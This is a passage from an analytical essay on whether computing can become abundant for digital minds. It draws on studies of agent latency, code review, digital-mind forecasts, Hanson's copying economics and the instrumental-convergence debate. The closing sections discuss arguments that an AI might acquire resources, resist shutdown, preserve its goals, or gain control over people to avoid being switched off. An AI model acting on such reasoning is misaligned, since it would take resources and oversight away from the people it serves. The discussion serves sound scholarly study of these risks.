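| *AgentCgroup* | Command-line tasks | 55–60%, including start-up |
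| Chang and colleagues | Desktop tasks | Over 70% |
| Chang and colleagues | Machine-learning research | 90% |

The three results for desktop tasks all come from OSWorld, yet they range from 1% to over 70%. They differ partly because researchers count different things. According to *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, this makes results hard to compare. But the share also depends on the model's speed, since the same interface takes up more of the total time when the model is faster. When Chang and colleagues ran their desktop agent's model on one request at a time, it needed 7 milliseconds per token, and the desktop took up most of the time. With four requests at a time, it needed 30 milliseconds per token, and the model became the bottleneck.

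The research agent in the last row spent 90% of its time running machine-learning experiments, so it would finish only 1.1 times as fast if its thinking took no time. This figure comes from one agent on one set of tasks and may not hold for AI research in general. Better hardware would shorten the experiments, but they use processors that could otherwise run more agents. Renting machines for the experiments made up over 99% of the estimated cost of this agent's work.

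### Waiting for people

Tests like these leave out the time that agents spend waiting for their users. Chang and colleagues also examined a day's records from a coding agent in commercial use, covering 35,037 sessions. In the median session, the model and its tools were working only 20% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent was waiting, for example for a person to approve a step or give another instruction. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted all night.

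If the model and its tools became infinitely fast, the median session would be only 20% shorter. This probably overstates the problem of waiting for users, since a user who goes to bed may be in no hurry. Users' pauses did raise costs, though, because the system cleared a conversation's cache after five minutes without use, and the model then had to process the text again when the user came back. This reprocessing happened at least once in 59% of sessions and accounted for almost a third of the estimated cost of running the model.

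Faster AI can also produce more work than people have time to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

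The company reached the goal in ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
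| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author.

Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues cannot say exactly how much of the extra output AI caused. Their main estimate is that AI made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure.

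The company dealt with its shortage of reviewers mainly by having people check less. Whether this was a good solution depends on what the skipped reviews would have caught. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure misses code that works today and will be hard to maintain in two years.

### Abundant information and scarce attention

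A reviewer's hour is a rival good, and the extra pull requests made it scarcer. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) compared information to the pair of rabbits his neighbours bought their daughter, which soon multiplied. Information uses up attention as rabbits use up lettuce, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce.

Simon also thought that recipients bear most of the cost of information (extracts in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). The time people spend reading a newspaper is worth far more than its price. He concluded that a computer saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information in place of people than it puts out.

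By this standard, an AI reviewer saves attention when it lets a person skip something and uses attention when it gives them more to read. AI review did both at the software company, where many changes no longer went to a human reviewer but about half of all comments now came from bots.

Scientific peer review has the same problem. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers used to treat a long, polished paper as a sign of careful work, which made sense when good writing took months. One author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing, and expects AI systems to eventually both write and review papers.

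Tests of AI reviewers suggest that they are useful but not yet a substitute for people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of papers that human panels had commented on, but made only 46% of the human panels' specific criticisms. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI, where 54% of the authors and committee members who responded found the AI reviews useful. However, 49% thought the reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said the reviews had changed their view of a paper.

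Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, extends Simon's question to advanced AI by asking what abundant intelligence would make scarce. One answer is expertise, because people have less reason to train for years if a machine can give expert advice. Abundant agency, the ability to get things done, makes collaboration scarce because people who can build alone have more to lose by working together. Abundant language makes it harder to know whether a person stands behind the words. Abundant praise from chatbots makes it harder for people to judge their own work, and abundant plausible nonsense hides the signals that once helped people tell good work from bad.

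The essay offers examples rather than measurements, and not all of its pairs are scarcities in the relevant sense. If people stop collaborating because they no longer need to, they may lose something valuable, but nobody has to ration it. The loss of signals fits better, because when a neat, detailed application no longer shows that the applicant is serious, someone has to spend scarce time checking.

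### Which waits can get shorter

Engineers can remove many of these delays, which exist because the software was designed for people. An agent with a direct connection to a program does not need screenshots. An agent that does use them can save time by taking several actions between screenshots. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action at a time, its average time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds, while its score stayed the same. Agents can also reuse each other's results. In one commercial search application, Chang and colleagues found that 27% of distinct queries came up more than once, and that these queries made up 67% of all searches.

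AI can also speed up paperwork. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI tool cut the time needed to draft applications for new-drug trials by about 97%. The paper describes the tool very enthusiastically, and the figure excludes the time experts then spend revising the text. Faster drafting also does not shorten the trials themselves.

Running experiments in parallel helps most when they do not depend on each other's results. When they do, it trades time for materials. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest of 1,023 doses that kills a bacterium, and each test takes a week. There are several ways to do it:

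| Method | Tests | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One dose at a time, halving the range after each result | 10 | 10 |
| 31 evenly spaced doses, then the 31 between the two that matter | 62 | 2 |
| Every dose at once | 1,023 | 1 |

The fastest method needs about a hundred times as many tests as the slowest, so it saves time but may require more laboratory space than is available. Every method takes at least a week, because the bacteria need that long to respond.

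A good simulation could reduce the number of physical tests, or even replace them when scientists know the underlying rules well. Astronomers, for example, can calculate where a planet will be in 50 years. Bacteria are harder to simulate because the model can leave out something nobody has discovered yet, and a physical test may be the only way to find it. Simulations also need processors, but if one ruled out 99% of drug candidates before laboratory testing, the rest of the work could go much faster.

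Some studies take a long time because they measure what happens over a long time. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years has to last at least five years. If a drug takes ten years to develop and five of those are spent following patients, doing everything else instantly would only halve the total time. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but they first need evidence that the sign predicts survival, which may itself take years to collect.

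Companies can choose to avoid some of the time AI systems spend waiting for people. They can let AI systems make decisions that staff used to make, which removes both the delay and the human check. They can also give an agent standing permission for routine steps, so an AI system might seek such access. But some questions are about a particular person, such as which of two designs a customer prefers. An agent could predict the answer and keep working, but it would still have to ask the customer to find out whether it was right.

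## Whether supply can catch up with demand

Better chips, memory and interfaces give digital minds more resources, but they end scarcity only if demand stops growing first. Menger's villagers had water to spare because they needed only 1,000 pails a day. Nobody knows how much computing digital minds would need, partly because nobody knows how many there will be.

### Demand tied to human needs

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities forecasts the number of digital minds up to 2050. He counts AI systems that show enough of five traits, including stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. He would count one model playing a hundred virtual friends on one set of chips as a hundred minds.

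His first method estimates demand. He lists possible uses, from virtual friends to military drones, and for each one he estimates when a good enough product will appear, how many customers might want it, how fast they will adopt it and what share of the products would count as minds. Each input is a range, and a computer draws random values from these ranges many times. For example, he gives a 50% chance that nobody ever develops robot pets. If someone does, he estimates that they will arrive between 2028 and 2032 and that 10–30% of the target customers will eventually buy one.

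His second method estimates supply:

number of minds = world AI computing capacity × share used for digital minds ÷ capacity per mind

All three inputs are very uncertain. His scenarios for capacity in 2050 range from 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 operations per second, and the share could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%. A mind might need 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, or 1.4 × 10^12, enough for a small language model to process 100 tokens a second.

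The table compares his demand forecasts with the supply in his moderate scenario, in which digital minds get 0.01% of capacity.

| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high | Supply, if minds are like a small language model | Supply, if minds are like a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 62,000 |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 745,000 |
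| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 3.3 million |

Supply exceeds median demand if the minds are small. If they are brain-sized, running all 1.3 billion at once in 2050 would take about 4% of the world's AI computing, 400 times the share in the table. But most would be idle most of the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week, because most people do not spend much time with their friends. If every mind were active for six hours a week, the share would fall to about 0.15%.

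Shiller concludes that computing is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. He thinks people's interest, their comfort with person-like machines and how much they feel they need them will matter more. His supply figures are probably too high, since they count peak operations per second, and chips often run below their peak because data arrives too slowly from memory. But the ranges are so wide that this hardly changes the conclusion.

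A resource can still be scarce even if it is not a hard limit. If demand did outrun supply, Shiller expects buyers to pay for more chips, and he does not rule out spending of $5 trillion a year, which would require people to give up a great deal else.

Shiller's forecast also depends on what the digital minds are used for. One person can talk to only so many friends, so demand for digital friends grows with the human population. Research has no such limit, and Shiller writes that fields like mathematics and biochemistry could use almost unlimited computing. He expects a virtual researcher to work continuously and live through ten subjective years per calendar year. Virtual researchers and office workers add little to his median forecast because companies may never build them as minds, but they add a lot to his average forecast for 2050, which is 12 billion, nine times the median.

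### Computers that people already leave idle

Rosenbauer (2026), in *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation*, argues more broadly that demand for computing can run out. Rosenbauer, who founded a computing company, thinks most people have more computing than they know how to use well. He points out that a laptop costing less than $1,000 can carry out trillions of calculations a second, while its owner mostly uses it for things a 30-year-old computer could do just as well. A laptop might process a simple record for everyone in the world in under an hour. Even in video games, which drove demand for decades, artists now add more to the cost than graphics chips do.

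This describes personal computers well, and it shows that demand for a particular use can level off. It fits data centres less well, because an idle laptop cannot run a trillion-weight model for someone waiting in a queue. Rosenbauer says that language models' demand for hardware "has no visible ceiling", although he doubts that every company will want agents that use billions of tokens.

He also argues that supply depends on demand. The masks used to print a chip's circuits cost about $1 million for an older 28-nanometre chip and $40 million for a 3-nanometre one, and chip factories are also becoming more expensive. If customers stop wanting more computing, nobody will pay for the next factory. Progress in chips could then stop soon after people had enough computing, leaving little spare capacity for a new use that needed a thousand times as much.

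### Copies that compete for the same work

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that copying would make most uploads (computer models of scanned human brains) poor even as the economy got richer. A new copy would need no childhood or training and could start work at once.

One of his examples is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is offered a loan to buy the hardware for a copy of herself. She does not care whether there are more people like her, so she agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until there are so many contract lawyers that another would earn too little. Most uploads might refuse, but a few willing ones would be enough, because each could become millions. The wage would then fall to about the lowest that any of them would accept.

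Suppose clients spend $1 million a day on contract work, and running one AI lawyer costs $10 a day, including loan repayments. With 1,000 lawyers, each earns $1,000 a day, so making another copy is very profitable. With 100,000, each earns only the $10 it costs to run, and copying no longer pays. If cheaper hardware then cuts the running cost to $1 a day, copying resumes until a million lawyers earn $1 a day each. There are then ten times as many lawyers, but each still earns only enough to cover its running costs.

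If clients spent more in total because fees were lower, there would be even more copies, but each copy's wage would still fall to the cost of running it.

Copies could also multiply much faster than factories can make chips. Suppose capacity doubles every year and the number of copies doubles every month. After t months, the capacity per copy, as a fraction of its starting level, is:

2^(t/12) ÷ 2^t

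| Months | Capacity | Copies | Capacity per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 8 | 1/7 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 64 | 1/45 |
| 12 | 2 | 4,096 | 1/2,048 |

If the copies started at human speed and shared the hardware equally, after a year each would need more than five and a half years to experience one day. Faster chip production would not change this pattern much, since capacity per copy would still fall to 1/64 within a year even if capacity doubled every two months. In practice, copying would slow down long before then, because new copies could not earn enough to pay for their hardware. After that, the number of copies could grow only about as fast as capacity.

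### What could stop the copying

Hanson suggested that copying might stop when uploads decided that such badly paid lives were not worth creating, or when wages fell too low for a copy to pay for its own hardware. He thought the uploads' values would stop it early only if those values stayed fixed, and he expected them to change. Uploads who accept hard lives would make more copies, the copies would share their values, and lenders would prefer such uploads because they are more likely to repay.

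He did not expect the copies to become as poor as possible. A lineage that made copies only for companionship would eventually lose out to one that invested its money well, and some leisure might make workers more productive. A copy that earned only its running costs might still be healthy and live in beautiful virtual scenery. But it could not afford to think for longer or save much for a bad month, and if its money ran out, its owner or lender could switch it off.

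In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines a society in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most of the work for wages close to the cost of running them. His formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives a similar result for machines in general. In the model, machines at first do a few jobs and make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Once machines can do most jobs, they mainly replace human workers, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

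Copying is less likely to lower wages if the original can control it. A family of copies could act like a monopoly and limit its numbers to keep its fees high, and Hanson thought some families would. This works only if no equally good lawyer outside the family starts making copies of themselves.

The operators of today's AI systems decide how many copies to run and keep the money. The systems do not collect wages or take out loans to copy themselves. Operators will still add copies as long as each brings in more than it costs, and competition between them pushes the price of the work towards the running cost. Hanson's mechanism therefore requires spare hardware, customers and rival operators, but not a mind that wants to copy itself.

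### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Copying also affects what a fair share would be. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write that fast reproduction could push wages down to what a machine needs to keep running, which might be too little to feed a human. They also write that if every new mind had a right to public support, no budget would be large enough. Suppose a basic-income fund pays $1,000 a month to each of 1,000 people. If 99,000 digital minds join on equal terms and the fund stays the same size, everyone gets $10 a month, which might keep a digital mind running but would be too little for a human to live on.

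Dividing the money according to who would benefit most would not help the humans either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life, or far more if the minds ran faster than humans. They call beings that get unusually large benefits from resources "super-beneficiaries". A world full of them could contain much more well-being than ours, but even with more energy available, each unit would have a more valuable alternative use.

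Some super-beneficiaries might need very few resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a mind a preference that is easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. A fixed population of such minds would have almost everything it wanted. But because each mind needs so little, anyone who thinks it good to create happy minds has a reason to make as many as possible. Low resource needs per mind therefore lead to abundance only if something else limits the number of minds.

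"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" argues that humans and digital minds need not fight over everything. Giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries (digital minds that get far more well-being from resources than humans do) and 0.01% to humans could be almost ideal for both, because an economy with digital minds might be much larger. If it had a million times today's resources, 0.01% would be 100 times what humanity has now. However, the humans' share would be difficult to protect once they were a tiny minority.

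### Why cheaper computing can increase total use

In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power would be worth using in more places. The same can happen with computing, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, e:

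new use ÷ old use = (old price ÷ new price)^e

| If the price falls by 90% and e is | Use becomes | Spending becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 0.32 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times as high |

Cheaper computing increases use in all three rows of the table. When the price elasticity of demand is above 1, it also increases total spending, so efficiency gains lead buyers to use more chips and electricity overall.

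Recent data look like the last row. Shiller cites estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year, while the total capacity of the chips Nvidia can supply doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. These figures imply that spending on this capacity rises by about 77% a year. Demand for tokens was growing even faster, about tenfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, while Zhu found that the price per token at equal quality fell by about 40%. If both trends held for the same year, spending on tokens of constant quality would rise sixfold.

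Falling prices almost certainly don't explain all of the growth in Nvidia's capacity; if they did, the elasticity would be about 3. AI models also became much better, so people would have wanted more computing even at the old price. Companies are also building ahead of demand, and Rosenbauer calls their spending a wager that more uses will appear. A fair test would need a period when prices fell and the quality of AI models stayed the same.

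Total use of computing has kept rising as prices have fallen, but the evidence does not show how much of the rise was caused by lower prices. Rising use does not prove that computing is scarce, since a village could double its use of a brook without anyone going thirsty. The queues and memory shortages of 2026 are better evidence of scarcity, because some buyers went without.

### Who may make copies

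Shiller's forecast and Hanson's theory make different assumptions about who creates minds, so they conflict less than they seem to. Shiller assumes that people will build minds to serve human needs. One of his categories, free agents, is for AI systems that pursue their own goals without a job or an owner. He expects few of them, since most people have little reason to build one. But he also writes that some might reproduce if nobody regulated them, which could lead to very large numbers. He says his demand model leaves out this case, which is the one Hanson's theory is about.

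Rules could limit the copying of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare such copying to a machine that lets anyone turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They think human societies would quickly limit the machine's use, perhaps with quotas or by making parents put up a bond large enough to cover the child's needs. If a digital mind cost $1,000 a year to run and a similar bond had to cover 50 years, a parent with $1 million could create 20 copies, ignoring interest.

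However, if many parents post bonds in money and then bid for the same processors, the price of computing rises and $50,000 no longer covers 50 years. Reserving processors and electricity for each copy would work better, because nobody could promise the same machine to two copies.

Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, and would have used the money to compensate people who lost out. He doubted that a ban would hold without a world government or strong international agreements, because uploading would go ahead in some other country and people could copy in secret. Secret copying is a serious problem for stored files, but the data centres needed to run a billion copies would be much harder to hide, so a government that cannot stop people from copying files might still be able to limit how many minds run.

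### Goods that others have to lack

Limits on copying would not satisfy wants that depend on having more than someone else. Economists call the things wanted in this way positional goods, and rank in a game is one example. Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world" where technology can provide almost anything, but *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) notes that he makes an exception for positional goods such as coming first in a contest.

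In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gave the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first needs a longer one, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that people a century later would hardly need to work, but by Bostrom's rough estimate they work only about 25% less. Bostrom thinks this is partly because people spent much of their extra wealth on keeping up with the neighbours.

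The abstract of *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) similarly predicts that, in whole societies, contests for status become more prominent as people meet their basic needs. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* calls Bostrom's "post-scarcity" label slightly misleading because land would also remain limited, and people could spend much of their new wealth on housing.

Digital minds may not care about status, but they could still end up in contests because of their work. Suppose two law firms use AI to fight over a contract worth $1 million, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the computing the two firms use. If they spend x and y dollars on computing, the first firm's expected profit is:

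1,000,000 × x ÷ (x + y) − x

Each firm does best by spending $250,000 when the other spends the same, and each wins half the time. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, each still spends $250,000 and wins half the time, but buys ten times as much computing. With ten firms instead of two, total spending rises from $500,000 to $900,000.

This is the economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest, and it leaves out any benefit to other people. For example, better legal work might prevent future disputes. But when all that matters is beating a rival, cheaper computing gives neither side what it wants. This demand is also very hard to satisfy, because how much computing is enough depends on how much the rival has.

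### How long abundance could last

Let N be the number of minds, w the computing each one wants, and C the computing available. Everyone can have what they want at the same time only if:

N × w ≤ C

Computing supply could probably catch up with demand for minds that serve ordinary human needs. If 10 billion people in 2050 each had five digital companions or assistants active for six hours a week, about 1.8 billion minds would run at once, assuming usage was spread evenly. In Shiller's moderate scenario, running them would take 5.5% of the world's AI computing if they were brain-sized, and less than 0.01% if they were the size of a small language model. People might then treat a conversation with an assistant as free, much as they treat a web search today.

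This surplus would disappear if each brain-sized mind used 20 times as much computing, for example to think longer before speaking, or if minds could copy themselves freely. Even if ordinary chips became 5,000 times as efficient, copies that doubled every month would use up the gain in just over a year. Weak post-scarcity therefore needs limits on both the number of minds and how much each one wants, unless capacity can keep growing as fast as total demand. Capacity cannot grow forever, because energy is finite and every known method of computing uses some.

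Computing could become scarce even if most minds were content with what they had. A single copy that doubled every month could become a billion in 30 months if it could pay for the hardware. To stay comfortable, the others would need a share of computing that the newcomers could not take or tax away. Owning processors would help, but Shiller estimates that a top GPU lasts five to eight years, and its owner also has to buy electricity. If the newcomers bid up the prices of processors and electricity, a mind with modest wants could become poor even if those wants never grew.

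Hanson expected copying to lower wages but raise total wealth, so his answer was to own part of the growing wealth. Someone who owned shares or land, or had lent money to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. Such a mind could live in weak post-scarcity for a long time while working minds in the same data centre earned just enough to keep running.

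## What this implies for how AI systems would pursue resources

An AI that cared only about digital things, such as proving theorems or decorating a virtual world, might seem to have no reason for conflict with people. It would have no use for farmland or a sea view, so we might expect it to leave the physical world to us.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably lead to human extinction. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the book's website, they write that there is no digital realm apart from physical infrastructure. They compare the AI to humans, who evolved above ground and have no instinct for copper, yet dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal. People also make a lot of silage (fermented grass), which they don't eat, to feed cattle. An AI could likewise use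 matter and energy to build more computers, cool the ones it has, and launch probes to collect more resources.

This reply shows that physical things would be useful to an AI with purely digital goals. It doesn't show how much of them the AI would want, or whether getting them would be worth the effort. Very few people mine copper, for example, even though it is useful to nearly everyone.

### The same means for different goals

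The general argument, instrumental convergence, comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and from Bostrom (2012). It has four steps:

1. Intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. A brilliant system could want nothing except to calculate more digits of π. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Whatever the agent wants, it is more likely to succeed with more energy, processors and money. It is also more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps its present goal and becomes more capable.
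3. A capable agent will work this out, so it will probably try to get these things.
4. People use many of the same resources and could switch the agent off, so its plans may conflict with theirs.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions. A very clever system with the goal of calculating digits of π would use its intelligence to do so, and would not conclude that the goal was pointless.

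Bostrom used the same goal, calculating digits of pi, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. There is always another digit to find, so more hardware always helps. In many situations, the AI would therefore have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate people who might get in its way. This argument does not depend on the AI having any of the biological drives that Heylighen and Morris say it lacks.

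### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

Much of the criticism concerns the inference from "resources would help an agent" to "the agent will pursue them". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could have several goals too. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would also have to show that AI systems would pursue resources so far that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not establish this.

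Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people abroad. Heylighen argues that a superintelligent AI would keep more than one of its values, because an intelligent system needs many values to cope with an unpredictable world.

Even for an agent with a single goal, resources may not be worth what it takes to get them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire because he values his time more. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources on the way to the shop would delay the milk.

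The length of the job makes a big difference here. Suppose a job takes T hours on an agent's current hardware, and getting twice as much hardware takes t hours, during which no other work gets done. The extra hardware saves time only if:

t + T/2 < T, or t < T/2

Suppose an agent needs 10 hours to get hardware that would double its speed. It should not bother for a one-hour errand, such as Gallow's milk example. For a 1,000-hour job it should, because it would then finish in 510 hours. Calculating digits of π, Bostrom's example, never ends, so the time saved eventually exceeds the time spent getting the hardware. Most real work is somewhere between a short errand and an endless calculation. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also hold that whether resources become valuable to a system as a means depends on the system and the constraints it works under.

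Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while other moves keep several states within reach. Staying on is the better choice for most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

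Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same method implies that most agents would go there and stay. If the objection is that these ways of counting sheep are all worth about the same to the agent, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what an agent would do. Thorstad adds that most of the things he could do to an old lady crossing the street are crimes, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one.

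This objection is strong against the argument that counts possible goals, but weaker against the simpler argument about long jobs, because training doesn't pick goals at random. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing large jobs also rewards whatever helped it finish them, which could include getting more processors.

Thorstad also offers evidence that language models understand moral limits. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused and explained why. However, a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools and a deadline. Renting another thousand servers also breaks no obvious moral rule, so even an agent with excellent morals could add to the demand for computing. Thorstad's argument is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that AI systems would use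 theft or violence to get resources.

### What an agent with unknown goals would choose

Gallow and the philosopher Christian Tarsney both ask what a rational agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its goals, but reach different conclusions.

Gallow imagines picking an agent's desires at random. He proves that an agent with two options is equally likely to prefer either, so it is no more likely to take extra processors than to leave them. With three or more options, the agent is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An option with one certain outcome could be exactly what the agent wants or exactly what it hates, while an option with many possible outcomes mixes good and bad, so it is less likely to be the best one available. In one of his examples, the agent's chances of choosing each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

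He also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more options later, but none towards acquiring resources as such. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles on outcomes, that it can choose from. An agent with extra computing can ignore it and do whatever it could have done before, so the extra computing never makes the agent worse off. If it improves the agent's ability to reach every kind of outcome, then under nearly all possible goals the agent would prefer to have it and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney admits that this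 picture is idealised, since real choices usually open some possibilities and close others.

The disagreement comes partly from what an agent can care about in each model. In Gallow's model, taking the processors always leads to a different world from leaving them, and a random desire could be a desire not to take them. In Tarsney's model, both choices can lead to the same final outcome, and the agent cares only about that outcome. Tarsney's model better fits an agent that searches for drug molecules and has no preferences about the processors themselves. An agent that has learned from human writing that taking things is wrong does care about how it gets them, as an agent in Gallow's model can, but its desires are hardly random.

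Tarsney also proves that, without knowing something about an agent's goals, we cannot always tell which of two options gives it more useful power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with A | Chance of a good outcome with B |
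|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection from the one bad outcome and might prefer a backup generator, while the agent that is hard to please wants to improve its small chance of success and might prefer a bigger computer.

These differences shrink as power becomes nearly absolute. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would have little reason to prefer any other position, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining that much power, which an ordinary agent deciding whether to rent a server does not have.

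### Goals that a limited amount can satisfy

A satiable goal is one that an agent can almost fully achieve with a limited amount of resources. Let R be the resources an agent has and k a constant that measures how much it needs. A simple formula for how well it achieves such a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

value = 1 − e^(−R/k)

With resources of 5k, the agent has a value of 0.993. Suppose it could take a gamble with a 99% chance of doubling its resources and a 1% chance of losing everything. Doubling would raise the value to 0.99995, so the gamble is worth 0.99 × 0.99995, or about 0.990. That is less than 0.993, so the agent should refuse.

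If value were proportional to R, the same gamble would be worth 0.99 × 2R, or 1.98R. The agent would nearly double its expected value and should accept.

For the satiable agent, the greatest risk of total loss worth taking in order to double its resources is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R/k)):

| Resources | Value now | Value after doubling | Greatest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.632 | 0.865 | 27% |
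| 2k | 0.865 | 0.982 | 12% |
| 5k | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 0.7% |
| 10k | 0.99995 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.005% |

An agent that values resources in proportion to their quantity would accept up to a 50% risk of losing everything for a chance to double its holdings. Its willingness to take this gamble would not decrease as its holdings grew.

Satiable goals therefore make risky grabs for resources unattractive, but they do not remove an agent's interest in resources. The value in the formula never reaches 1, so the agent would still take more if it could do so without giving anything up or taking any risk. An agent with very little could also be quite reckless, since at k it would accept a one-in-four chance of ruin.

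The agent also has to protect the resources it already has. Suppose it has 5k and a 2% chance of losing everything in a power cut. Its expected value is then 0.98 × 0.993, or 0.973. If it spends k on a backup site that cuts the risk to 0.1%, its expected value rises to 0.981, so it wants security, like Tarsney's easily pleased agent. A backup site is fairly harmless, but an agent that thought people might switch it off could reduce that risk by gaining control over them.

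Rivals can also turn a satiable goal into an open-ended one. An AI trying to win a single court case has a limited aim, but as with the two law firms, the computing it needs depends on how much the other side buys. Even if an AI working for a company has no wants of its own, its owner may earn a little more from every extra processor, in which case the demand for hardware depends on the owner's goals.

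### Which resource is worth having

Saying that an AI system would seek "more resources" predicts little, because the system can have plenty of one resource and be very short of another. The predictions below are inferences from how computers work, not observations of AI systems. They assume an agent that understands its own bottlenecks and is free to act on them.

| What holds the agent back | What it would seek | What would help little |
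|---|---|---|
| Processor time or power | Chips and electricity, wherever they are cheapest | Faster connections |
| Memory | More or faster memory close to the processor | Faster arithmetic |
| Signal delay | Hardware near whatever it waits for | Distant hardware, however cheap |
| Interfaces | Permission, trust, money and human help | Faster thinking |

The agent from earlier, which has to simulate ten million drug molecules by Friday, can run each simulation independently, so a processor in Iceland is as good as one next door. But if the data centre is already using all the electricity it can get, another rack of chips won't help, and the agent would do better to look for a power contract or for chips that do more computation per watt.

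A language model writing for one user needs memory bandwidth. It spends nearly all its time reading memory, so doubling the bandwidth would nearly double its speed. During the memory shortage of 2026, such a system would have competed for memory with makers of phones and games consoles.

The research agent that Chang and colleagues studied spent 90% of its time running experiments. Thinking twice as fast would shorten its work by 5%, while running the experiments twice as fast would shorten it by 45%. Once the experiments ran fast enough, something else would limit its speed, perhaps waiting for a person to approve the next experiment.

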